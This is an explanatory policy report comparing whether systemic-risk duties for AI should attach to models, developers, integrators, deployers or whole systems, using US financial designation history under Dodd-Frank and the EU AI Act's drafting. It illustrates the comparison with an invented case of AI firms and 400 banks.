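# What systemic-risk duties for AI should attach to: the model, its developer, the deployed service or the whole system

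## What a systemic designation is and what it can attach to

A systemic designation is a legal act or rule that singles out an actor, an artifact or a service for extra duties because its failure or misuse could harm a whole market or society. Since 2010, for example, US law has let regulators designate individual financial firms whose collapse could spread to others. For artificial intelligence, legislators and scholars disagree about the unit of designation, which is the kind of thing to single out. The candidates are the trained model, the firm that trains it, the firm that builds it into a product or service, and the larger system in which many models, tools and users interact.

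Under a designation, extra duties apply only once somebody or something falls into a category, and everyone outside the category owes only what the ordinary law requires. An ordinary rule, by contrast, binds everyone who does a certain thing. The ban on fraud applies to a lender with ten customers and to one with ten million, and a prosecutor does not have to prove the lender's status before relying on it.

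Sorting models is therefore a legal procedure, and Article 52 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, sets out a fairly full one. A firm must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the Act's condition, or of learning that it will. The firm may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A firm that wants such a decision reassessed must wait six months and give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date.

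Designating only a few has practical advantages. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that regulators have little time and technical competence to spare, and that a narrow category leaves startups alone. But every category has a boundary, and people change their behavior to stay outside it. Toner and Fist, reporting in 2023 on workshops about defining the most advanced AI, give an example from US finance. Banks must report transactions above $10,000, so many people and businesses split large transactions into smaller ones.

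### Trigger, addressee and scope of duties

Arguments about whether to "regulate the model" or "regulate the company" often confuse three separate choices. The trigger is the fact that makes the duties apply, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, a firm's revenue, or the number of people who use a service. The addressee is the legal person who must carry out the duties. The scope of duties is what the addressee must assess and control.

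Only a person in the legal sense, meaning a human being, a company or a public body, can be an addressee. A model cannot file a notification, hire a tester or pay a fine, so when a legislator "designates a model", a firm takes on duties because of a fact about the model. For example, under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the same Commission text, a model is presumed to belong in the category once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The published list is a list of models, but the duty to notify falls on the model's provider, the firm that puts it on the market.

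The scope of a duty can be much broader than its trigger. Article 55 of the Act (reproduced by SpringLex, 2024) requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, marketing or use. The duty therefore covers what customers do with the model, even though it is triggered by a number about the training run that was fixed before the model had any customers. The scope can also be narrower than the trigger. For example, a law could apply to every firm above a certain revenue but require only a published test report on that firm's most capable model.

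Ball and Ramakrishnan want the main trigger for regulation to be a feature of the firm rather than the model, for example annual spending of more than $1 billion on AI research and development. They also describe a mixed design, in which the law would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model above a set amount of computation, and would cover that developer's risky activities as a whole. They think this design would secure many of the benefits of regulating firms but keep the weaknesses of a model-based trigger.

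They argue for a firm-wide scope by comparing banks with drug makers. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a pill that has already shipped does not usually become riskier because of what its manufacturer does later. They argue that AI is more like banking. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, and no test of any one model would reveal either failure. The comparison fits a model that the developer runs on its own servers better than one that anybody can download, since the developer cannot alter copies that others hold. It also does not settle which trigger to use.

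In choosing what triggers a designation, a regulator has to weigh how closely a measure tracks risk against how early it is available. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) describes training computation as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. Each step loses some accuracy, but a developer can estimate computation before training begins. Capabilities generally can't be measured until the model exists, and risk is even harder to measure. The number of users is another possible trigger, or part of one. The European Commission may consider it, along with a model's access to tools, when it designates a model by decision. Bullock and colleagues doubt that facts about deployment are usually a good enough guide to risk to be used alone, but they consider them useful where harm grows with the number of users.

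### Models, systems and the firms around them

In everyday speech, "model" can mean anything from a file of numbers to a finished chatbot. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic records and more than 80 official and technical documents for definitions, and found that many of them blurred the line between model and system. For present-day neural networks, they propose defining a model narrowly as its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture that determines how to compute with them. They would define an AI system as one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and whatever else connects the parts.

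Under this reading, a firm's standing instructions for a chatbot and any database the chatbot consults belong to the system. A small set of parameters trained and added to an existing model belongs to the model. Safety filters can belong to either, depending on whether they contain trained parameters. The definitions agree with the AI Act's explanatory text, which treats a model as a component that becomes a system only with further parts such as a user interface. The European Commission accordingly says that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system.

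Companies use the terms "model" and "system" more loosely. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filters. Where the line between model and system is drawn can affect who is prosecuted. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court faulted them rather than the underlying model because it found that the parts they had added had elicited the behavior.

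This report takes most of its terms for the firms and people involved from Article 3 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The nearest term in US statutes is "developer". A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. An integrator, which the Act calls a downstream provider, builds a model into a system. Usually another firm trained the model, but the Act's term also covers a firm that builds on its own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the integrator and "user" for the EU's deployer, so its argument is given below in the EU's terms.

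Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers in a format that computers use for very large and very small values. The total doesn't depend on speed, so a slow machine running for a year can reach the same total as a fast one running for a week. What should be included is not fully settled. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should include the computation that produced artificial training data, or count twice the part of a run that had to be repeated after a crash.

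A composite system is a group of models, tools, users and firms whose joint behavior produces an outcome that none of them controls alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: one is a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Together they could pose a risk that neither poses separately. A developer that owns both models can keep them apart, so the system is fully composite only when they belong to different firms.

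### An invented case

The following firms do not exist. They make it possible to compare different laws on the same facts.

| Party | Annual revenue | Training compute | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | $2 billion | 2×10^26 FLOP | Trains a general-purpose model |
| Firm B | $80 million | A further 3×10^25 FLOP on A's model | Tunes the model, adds tools and sells the result as an agent |
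| 400 banks | Varies | None | Deploy B's agent; their agents transact with one another |
| Firm C | $20 million | 9×10^24 FLOP | Trains a model that performs far better when given much computation at the time of use |

Firm A is a provider. Firm B is an integrator. It has changed A's model by tuning it, with 15% as much computation as A used, and has built a system around the model by adding tools, e.g. for reading accounts and sending payments. B sells an agent, which is software that chooses and carries out the steps towards a goal the customer sets. The banks are deployers. They have not trained any model, but they know their own accounts and customers far better than A or B does.

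The agents of any two of the 400 banks may deal with each other, which makes 79,800 possible pairs. Each bank has a contract with B, but it may not have one with the other 399 banks about how their agents should behave towards one another. Each bank also sees only its own side of each transaction.

Firm C used less than a twentieth of A's training compute. Its model works through a problem before answering, as a type of model that became common after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 does. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more time to work through them. The capability of C's model therefore depends partly on how much computation someone pays for when it runs. C can cap that amount if it runs the model on its own servers, but customers who run their own copies set the amount themselves.

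### The test for judging a unit

A firm can carry a duty to control a risk only if it can do something about that risk. Reed and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Fraser and Suzor, argue that coherent accountability requires the same party to have both knowledge and control at the same time. They find that AI supply chains tend to separate the two. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how others will use it. The integrator adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developer. The deployer understands its own business but may never hear of a defect found further up the chain.

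So the test for any unit of designation is who it makes responsible for each risk. For some risks, this will be an addressee who can find out about the risk and change something that matters. For others, it will be an addressee who lacks the knowledge or the means, or there will be nobody responsible at all.

In the invented case, where a duty works best can depend on the risk. Suppose the model A trained can find security holes in banking software. A can test for this and retrain the model, so a duty on A is well placed, while the same duty on a bank would achieve little. Now suppose B has let the agent send payments of any size. B can fix that in an afternoon. A may not know that the payment tool exists, and may be able to intervene only by cutting B off altogether.

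In the hardest example, no product is defective. Suppose each bank's agent withdraws money from any bank whose own agent has begun to delay payments. This is sensible caution for a single bank, but if 400 banks run the same agent, one delayed payment could set off withdrawals that drain a healthy bank within hours. A's model has passed its tests, B's agent works as sold, and each bank has kept within its own limits. A law that required A, B and each bank to control the risks of its own product or its own use could leave nobody responsible for this risk.

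Giving a duty to someone who is unable to act makes them formally responsible but doesn't solve the problem. Porter, Ryan and Habli, writing about increasingly autonomous systems, warn that keeping a human "in the loop" can leave the nearest operator with the blame for failures they had limited control over or knowledge of. A company can be in a similar position. In *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, sees a risk that firms deploying closed-access models lack meaningful control over all the processing of personal data. The 400 banks could easily be in that position.

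One could object that a legislator need not look for somebody with control. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the problem of "many hands", in which many people each contribute a little to a harm, has already prompted arguments for strict liability, which makes somebody pay whether or not they were at fault. Strict liability may well be a good way to compensate victims, but it is a weaker way to prevent a collapse that no later payment could undo, because a firm that cannot reduce a risk can only insure against it, charge more or leave the market.

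A better objection is that the law can change who is able to act. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a deployer may not know of a risk, and each calls for a different remedy. Sometimes a supplier knows of the risk but doesn't disclose it, most likely to protect commercial secrets, and a duty to disclose would help. Sometimes the supplier doesn't know either, so somebody has to run tests. Sometimes the risk comes from the way separate technologies interact and appears only in use. Disclosure and testing by each firm on its own would not reliably reveal that kind of risk, so somebody would need to be able to watch all 400 agents at once and have the power to slow them down.

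## Finance: designating firms, then activities, 2010 to 2026

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress tried to give somebody that kind of overview of finance. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which the heads of the main US financial regulators meet under the Treasury Secretary to look for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The Council's most contested power is over nonbanks, which are financial companies other than banks, such as insurers, finance companies and fund managers.

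Congress was thinking of AIG, an insurance group that nearly collapsed in 2008. One AIG subsidiary had insured other firms against losses on mortgage securities. Several other subsidiaries had lent out their securities and invested the cash they received in mortgage bonds. When those bonds lost value, customers of both businesses demanded cash within the same few weeks, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent AIG $85 billion to prevent its collapse. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group for stricter rules, names AIG among the firms whose part in the crisis led Congress to act.

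### How section 113 singles out a firm

Section 113 of the Act, codified as *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011), lets the Council place an individual nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision. The company must be mainly financial, which the Act defines elsewhere as having at least 85% of its revenue or assets tied to financial activities. A typical AI developer would not qualify, no matter how many banks relied on its model.

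The Council can act on either of two grounds. The first is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States. Here the Council assumes the company is in distress and assesses the effects on others. The second is that the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could pose the same threat, even if the company is financially healthy.

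The Council must consider ten listed factors, and may add any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate. The list includes the company's borrowing, its reliance on short-term funding, its dealings with other large financial firms, and how closely another regulator already supervises it. None of the factors has a fixed weight or a numerical limit. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The Council consults the company's main regulator, if it has one, and sends the company a written explanation of why it proposes to designate it.
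2. The company has 30 days to request a hearing, which the Council must schedule within another 30 days. The company can submit written material, but it may speak only if the Council agrees.
3. The Council gives its final decision and reasons within 60 days of the hearing. At least two-thirds of the voting members then serving must support designation, and the Treasury Secretary must be one of them.
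4. The company has 30 days to sue. The court can cancel the designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means badly reasoned.
5. The Council reviews each designation at least once a year and must lift it if the same majority finds that the grounds no longer apply.

In an emergency, the Council can vote by a two-thirds majority to skip or shorten the notice and hearing. It must tell the company within 24 hours, and the company can then contest the decision.

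The duties come mainly from section 165 of the Act. The Federal Reserve sets requirements for the firm's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), ready cash and risk management, and requires a plan for winding the firm up in an orderly way. It can enforce these rules much as it would against a company that owns a bank. The Council's decision triggers the duties, which fall on the firm and cover all of it, including parts that pose little danger themselves.

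If a company is organized to evade the law, the section also lets the Council put only its financial activities under supervision. The Federal Reserve can then require the company to move those activities into a separate holding company. A legislator could use the same approach to supervise a large retailer's AI division without supervising its warehouses.

The test for banks was simpler. Under the original Act, any bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets came under the stricter standards automatically, so it had no individual decision to challenge in court.

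### Four designations and how they ended

In 2012 the Council issued guidance with numerical thresholds for deciding which nonbanks to examine more closely as candidates for designation. A nonbank qualified if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. The Council eventually designated four companies, all on the ground that their financial distress could threaten the country's financial stability.

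| Company | Designation | Exit | Reason for the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The Council judged that AIG had become smaller and less risky |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | The company sold most of the business that had worried the Council |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | The Council revised its view of what a failure would do |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal court cancelled the designation |

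GE Capital, the finance arm of the manufacturer General Electric, had funded long-term loans partly with short-term borrowing, which lenders could refuse to renew in a panic. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. By the time the Council lifted the designation, GE Capital had cut its total assets by more than half, given up its US banks and sharply reduced its short-term borrowing.

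This is the best evidence that designating a firm can make it safer. Designation is costly for a company, but the reasons for it are published, and the company can have it lifted by removing those reasons. Daniel Schwarcz and David Zaring's *Regulation by Threat* (2017) argues that the power also influences companies the Council never designates, since they have a reason to avoid designation. It is hard to tell how much the designation mattered to GE, though, because many of its investors wanted it to leave finance anyway.

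The two insurers that the Council itself released are weaker evidence. AIG had sold large parts of its business both before and after its designation, and the Council released it by only six votes to three. Prudential was larger in 2018 than when the Council had designated it. The Council said that better analysis had changed its view of how Prudential's failure would affect markets, but the legal scholar Jeremy Kress argued in *The Last SIFI* (2018) that the decision was unwise and unlawful. ("SIFI" stands for systemically important financial institution.) Both insurers were also released before the Federal Reserve had finished writing capital rules for companies like them, so for several years they were designated without having all of the duties that were supposed to justify the designation.

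MetLife sued in January 2015, and Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington ruled for it in March 2016. She rejected MetLife's claim that it was ineligible for designation and did not find that the company was harmless, but she objected to the Council's reasoning in three respects.

Under its 2012 guidance, the Council was to consider a company's size, its links to other firms and how hard it would be to replace when assessing how much damage its distress could do. It was also to assess how vulnerable the company was to distress, based on its debt, funding and existing supervision. In MetLife's case, the Council assumed the distress and assessed only the damage. An agency may change its policy but must acknowledge the change, and the Council denied making one.

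Collyer also found the estimate of damage inadequate. The Council had added up what other firms stood to lose without properly allowing for collateral and other protections. It had not worked out which firms would be weakened, or how their losses would then significantly damage the economy. Finally, it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. On this point Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision about power-plant pollution that treated cost as part of deciding whether regulation was "appropriate".

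The demand to assess vulnerability is easier to defend as a reading of the Council's own guidance than as a reading of the Act. The test in Section 113 is whether a firm's distress "could" threaten financial stability, and the section doesn't mention how likely that distress must be. No higher court settled the matter, because the government dropped its appeal in January 2018, after a change of administration. MetLife is still the last firm the Council has designated, as American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes.

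### Title VIII: designating an activity

A designation under Section 113 always names a company. Title VIII of the same Act offers an alternative for the processes that move money and securities between financial firms: payment, clearing (working out who owes what to whom) and settlement (the final transfer). Shared systems that do this work, such as clearing houses, are called financial market utilities.

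Under section 804, the Council "shall designate" the utilities or the payment, clearing or settlement activities that it finds are, or are likely to become, systemically important. Designation again requires a two-thirds vote, including the chair's. Congress required the Council to act once it has made this finding, whereas under section 113 the Council "may" designate a company.

Activities are on the list because there is not always a utility to designate. In its findings in the U.S. Code, Congress noted that utilities can concentrate risk, and that the activities financial institutions conduct themselves are also an important source of it. A regulator can designate a clearing house that two hundred banks settle through, but if the banks settle directly with each other, it can designate only the practice. Standards for the practice would then bind every financial institution that engages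 in it, whatever its size.

The factors the Council must consider also differ from those in section 113. As reproduced by FindLaw, they include the exposure of the utility or institution to the parties it deals with, its interdependence with other systems, and the effect of "the failure of or a disruption to" the utility or activity. Because disruption is enough, a clearing house with plenty of capital could qualify if a software fault there would stop half the market from settling its trades.

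The Council has used this power to designate utilities, but never to designate an activity. It voted unanimously to designate eight utilities on July 18, 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supervision of U.S. Payment, Clearing, and Settlement Systems*. The Federal Reserve's *Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act* still gives the total as eight. Unlike the four nonbanks, the utilities have stayed designated through three changes of president, probably in part because running shared infrastructure is their whole business, so there was less to dispute about whether others depended on them.

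### From firms to activities, and back again

The move away from designating firms began with fund managers, before MetLife had won its case. In 2013 the Office of Financial Research, a research body inside the Treasury, published a report on how asset management could endanger financial stability. Fund managers replied that the report misunderstood their business. A bank that makes bad loans loses its own money and may fail, whereas a manager that buys bad bonds loses its clients' money, and if the manager fails, the clients can move their funds to another one. Section 113 already points to this difference by including as a factor how far a company manages assets "rather than" owning them.

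In July 2014 the Council told its staff to concentrate on the industry's products and activities. The best example is a fund that lets investors withdraw money every day but holds bonds that take weeks to sell. Investors who leave first get the full price, and those who stay bear the cost of hurried sales, so everybody has a reason to leave early. This problem comes from the fund's terms, so ten small managers could create as much of it as one large one. In 2016 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US funds, responded with rules requiring funds to manage their ability to pay investors who leave.

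The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, wrote in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) that it had long advocated an activities-based approach. Its members include companies that designation would have affected, so its support is not independent evidence, but the argument about whose money is at stake is sound without that support.

International regulators followed a similar path with insurers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the main economies, published a list of nine systemically important insurers in 2013, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial. It suspended the list at the start of 2020 and ended it in December 2022, so no insurer now carries the public label. Under the replacement, developed by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, supervisors monitor risky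 activities across the whole sector and still watch for a build-up of risk at individual insurers.

In the United States, the Council adopted new guidance in December 2019. The Council would first address risky products, activities and practices through the regulators that already had authority over them, and would consider designating a company only in rare instances. It also promised to compare costs and benefits and to assess how likely a company was to get into distress. The first review under the new approach, in 2020, showed that a review of an activity can become a review of firms when only a few firms carry it out. It covered the market in which investors buy and sell home loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dominate that market, and much of the Council's analysis was about whether they had enough capital.

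The Biden administration reversed all this. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), in effect since January 16, 2024, dropped the requirement to try an activities-based approach first, along with the tests of cost and likelihood. The Council wanted to be able to choose whichever tool suited a given threat, but it then designated no firms.

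### The proposal of March 2026

On March 25, 2026, the Council voted unanimously to propose a return to most of the 2019 approach. In the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to start with practices across markets "rather than single out individual firms". SEC Chair Paul Atkins had gone further in December. In remarks published by the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC's Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025), he called nonbank designation "misguided from the start" and said an activist Council could use it as a weapon against companies it disliked.

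Under the full proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), the Council would first monitor markets for products, activities or practices that could be dangerous. For each one, it would ask what could trigger the harm, how the harm would spread, how it would affect the financial system, and whether it could badly damage the wider economy. If the answers were worrying, the Council would turn to the existing regulators. Most of this work would be informal and private. The Council could also ask an agency in writing to explain what it plans to do and by when.

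Designation would remain as a backstop for a risk that this process "cannot" or does not adequately address. The Council would have to get past several further obstacles:

- It would have to find a threat of "severe" damage to the economy, where the 2023 framework asked only whether something could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity.
- It would have to conclude that the benefits of designation justified the costs, including costs to economic growth.
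- It would assess the likelihood of distress, although it would not have to show that distress was reasonably likely.
- It would tell the company and its regulators what they could do to remove the threat, and would generally expect them to do it within 180 days.

The last of these would let a company do what GE Capital did without being designated first. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell connects the tests of cost and likelihood to the MetLife judgment, which the Council would now be following by choice. The Council evidently does not expect to use the procedure much, since it based its paperwork estimate on one company a year spending 20 hours.

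The proposal would have the Council try its weaker, activities-based powers first and designate a company only if those failed. When the Council recommends tougher rules for an activity under section 120 of the Act, the agency that receives the recommendation does not have to follow it. The new written request would not oblige anyone to adopt a rule either. A designated company, by contrast, comes under a supervisor that can give it orders.

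The Council concedes in the Federal Register that working through several agencies may be less targeted than dealing with one firm, and that the extra steps could delay action against a threat that designation would have handled better. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other groups, opposes the proposal because it would make dangerous firms harder to designate.

The proposal was still not final at the end of September 2026, so the 2023 guidance remained in place. At the July meeting, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), staff presented the public comments and the Council was still working toward a final version. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which covers the next meeting, records votes on the budget and the previous minutes but none on the guidance.

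Congress may settle part of the question. In February 2026 the House passed a bill that, according to *Rep. Foster's Bipartisan FSOC Improvement Act Passes House* (2026), would require the Council to work with a company and its regulator on the company's risky activities before designating it as a whole. The bill then went to a Senate committee. Malinconico, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants it passed to end the "guidance ping-pong" between administrations. That complaint is fair whichever approach one prefers, because when the test for designation changes every few years, companies can't plan around it and supervisors can't build up experience with it.

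### What each approach misses

Kress, Patricia McCoy and Schwarcz set out the main case against replacing one approach with the other in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019). They argue that regulators had begun to treat the two approaches as substitutes, even though each addresses risks that the other does not. They do not oppose rules for activities.

They argue that a firm can be dangerous because of how its activities interact. At AIG, for example, one rule might have required the firm to hold cash against its insurance of mortgage securities, and another might have required cash against its securities lending. Each regulator could have thought its own rule adequate, but neither would have been responsible for checking whether both businesses would need the cash in the same week, which requires someone to examine the whole firm.

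Their other main argument is specific to the United States, where authority over finance is split among several federal agencies and, for insurance, fifty states. A single activity can fall under many of these regulators, and some may have no power to regulate it for financial stability. An activities-based approach works only if the relevant agencies have that power and are willing to act together, so Kress and colleagues would want major reforms before the United States relied on it.

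In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), Claudio Borio, Stijn Claessens and Nikola Tarashev of the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, offer a way to choose between entity-based and activity-based rules. They distinguish the two by what a rule constrains. An activity-based rule, such as a ban on misleading loan advertisements, limits an activity by itself, whoever carries it out. An entity-based rule, such as a bank's overall capital requirement, limits a firm's combination of activities.

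Which type of rule fits depends on the goal. A rule to protect borrowers from misleading advertisements should apply whatever the lender's size, because the harm is in the transaction. Rules for each transaction aren't enough to keep a lender from failing, because its survival depends on all its businesses together. Profits from one may cover losses in another, or both may lose money at once. The same loan can therefore be harmless on one firm's books and dangerous on another's, which is why Borio and colleagues reject the idea that the same activity should always get the same rule.

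The Council's proposal contains the best reply. If a regulator puts heavy duties on one firm but not its competitor, customers may move to the competitor for reasons unrelated to quality, and the risk moves with them. Rules for an activity apply to any firm that carries it out. This is a good reason to have such rules, but it does not answer the AIG problem, which is partly why the Council keeps designation as a backstop. The two sides disagree mainly about timing. Supporters of the proposal expect regulators to recognize a dangerous practice in time to deal with it, and to agree on who should do so. Kress and colleagues expect regulators to recognize it too late, so they want the most dangerous firms to be under supervision already.

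Each side can cite events since 2010. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. That was below the automatic threshold for the strictest treatment of banks, which Congress had raised from $50 billion to $250 billion five years earlier, although the Federal Reserve could still apply some stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. Over the weekend after the bank failed, the authorities guaranteed all of its deposits on the ground that its failure threatened the financial system.

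Archegos, a private investment firm that collapsed in 2021, was even further from being designated. It had built up huge positions in a few companies' shares through contracts with several banks. Each bank could see only its own contracts, not the total, and together the banks lost more than $10 billion. The financial system survived this easily. Designating the largest nonbanks earlier would not have revealed the problem, but requiring everyone to report such contracts might have.

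Money market funds, which investors use almost like bank accounts, show that rules for an activity can also go wrong. Investors rushed to withdraw from many of these funds in 2008, and the Council pressed the SEC for reform. In 2014 the SEC allowed certain funds to charge fees or suspend withdrawals when their ready cash ran low. When investors panicked in March 2020, this gave them a new reason to leave early, since they might otherwise be locked in. The Federal Reserve had to step in again. The SEC was right to regulate the activity, because no single fund was the cause, but its remedy encouraged the withdrawals it was meant to prevent.

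### What carries over to AI firms

Some US scholars have used financial regulation as a model for regulating AI developers, and since 2022 regulators have also begun designating technology companies that supply banks. The invented firms from the previous section help show how far the comparison between finance and AI holds.

Like Silicon Valley Bank, Firm C falls just below a regulatory threshold, in this case the EU's line for training compute, although its model may prove very capable in use. Any fixed line will leave out some firms like this. A regulator that can also designate firms individually could include C, but the MetLife case shows that it must explain why the firm is dangerous, follow its own published method and be ready to defend the result in court. That could take a year or more, in which time C might release two new models.

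Firm B has a small version of AIG's problem. Testing its tuned version of A's model without the payment tool, or the tool with a human operator, might reveal nothing alarming. The danger could come from combining the model and the tool, and B is best placed to examine that combination. This supports giving B duties that cover its whole product, even though its revenue is only $80 million.

The 400 banks that deploy B's agent are closer to investors in money market funds, since withdrawals that make sense for each bank can together cause a collapse. Designating the largest bank would do little about the other 399. An activity rule could cover them all, for example by limiting how much money an agent may withdraw in an hour without human approval. Title VIII is the nearest legal precedent, since it lets the Council designate a practice and requires it to consider disruption as well as failure.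 Banks at least have regulators who could enforce such a rule. If the 400 customers were hospitals, ports and power companies, the fragmentation that worries Kress and colleagues would be much worse.

GE Capital's exit is a poor precedent for firm A. GE Capital sold its loans to many buyers, so the failure of any one buyer would do less damage than its own failure would have done. But if A sold copies of its model to ten companies, each copy would be as capable as the original, and a thief could steal it from any of the ten. Such sales could bring A below a threshold for revenue or research spending while making the world less safe. An exit rule for AI would have to depend on what had happened to the model, including whether A had let people download it.

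The main tool of financial supervision, requiring firms to hold capital and ready cash, also has no close equivalent for AI. A run, in which customers and lenders all demand their money at once, can bring down a bank or insurer, and capital and ready cash make a run less likely or easier to survive. An AI developer has customers and creditors, but it doesn't owe its users money on demand. If Firm A held twice as much capital, its model would be just as good at finding security holes in banking software. Money could help A pay compensation or keep its service running for customers who depend on it, but it would not absorb the harm the way a bank's capital absorbs a bad loan. In the invented case, the run happens at the banks, and their own capital and the central bank's lending would have to stop it.

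For the same reason, the distress ground fits AI badly. A's bankruptcy could matter, for example if it dismissed its security staff or a creditor took possession of the model, but A could also do great harm while highly profitable. Section 113's other ground, the nature, scale and mix of a firm's activities, fits much better, but there is no record to learn from because the Council based all four of its designations on distress. The Council has never had to show a court how a financially healthy company's activities could threaten everybody else.

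## The EU moves from uses to models, 2021 to 2024

While US financial regulators were moving away from designating firms, the drafters of the EU AI Act added a way to designate models. They began with rules for particular uses of AI, wherever those uses occurred, and ended with a special category for the most capable models. The European Commission proposes EU laws such as this one. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, each amend the proposal and then must agree on one text, usually in closed negotiations called trilogues.

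### From intended purpose to foundation models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It would have banned a few uses, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most of the rest alone. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of applications to be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an account of the negotiations. As in product safety law, the main duties would have fallen on the provider of the finished system. A firm that supplied only the trained model inside it would have had to do little more than cooperate.

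Rules based on intended purpose suited narrow models. When a firm buys a model that sorts X-ray images, buyer and seller both know what it is for, and the buyer can ask for the information it needs. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, since the same model can write recipes and rank job applicants. According to the law firm Freshfields, the arrival of general-purpose AI persuaded legislators that the proposal had a gap.

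National governments tried to close the gap while keeping the focus on uses. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the law. France, which chaired next, wanted some of the high-risk duties to apply to these systems when customers used them for high-risk purposes. The Council adopted a version of the French approach under Czech chairmanship on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. As Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes, this version left the Commission to define the duties later. A provider could also avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

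Parliament was slower and could take ChatGPT into account. Two of its committees agreed on a text in May 2023. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* explains that the text added duties for providers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The full Parliament approved it on June 14. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, this was the first time the term "foundation model" had appeared in the legal text, and the duties applied whatever the model's risk category.

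Parliament's text moved the rules from systems to models. Providers would have had to work with independent experts to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to document any risks they could not remove. The text set no size threshold and did not yet single out a few models as systemic, so a small foundation model would have carried the same duties as the largest.

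### The tier for widely used systems

In October 2023 the negotiators began to favor extra duties for the biggest systems. Gulf News compared the plan to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which reserves its strictest duties for the largest platforms. Spain, which then chaired the Council, set out the idea on October 17 in a note to the other governments, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023).

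The note proposed three sets of duties. Providers of all foundation models would have to document and test them and give information to integrators. Providers of "very capable" foundation models would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, let approved outsiders attack the model to find its weaknesses, and submit to independent compliance checks. Providers of "general-purpose AI systems at scale", meaning finished systems in wide use, would have the same duties to manage risk and allow outside testing, because wide adoption could itself bring higher risks.

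A system would count as "at scale" once it had [10 000] registered business users or [45 million] registered end users. The square brackets marked figures that were still open. Forty-five million is about a tenth of the EU's population and is also the DSA's threshold for very large platforms. A provider above either figure could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the risks that come with wide adoption.

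Spain also raised the possibility of extending the duties to a smaller system if it created risks that nobody could adequately address at the level of the model. This extension could have covered the hypothetical Firm B, which sells one agent to 400 banks and so would have had far fewer than 10,000 business users.

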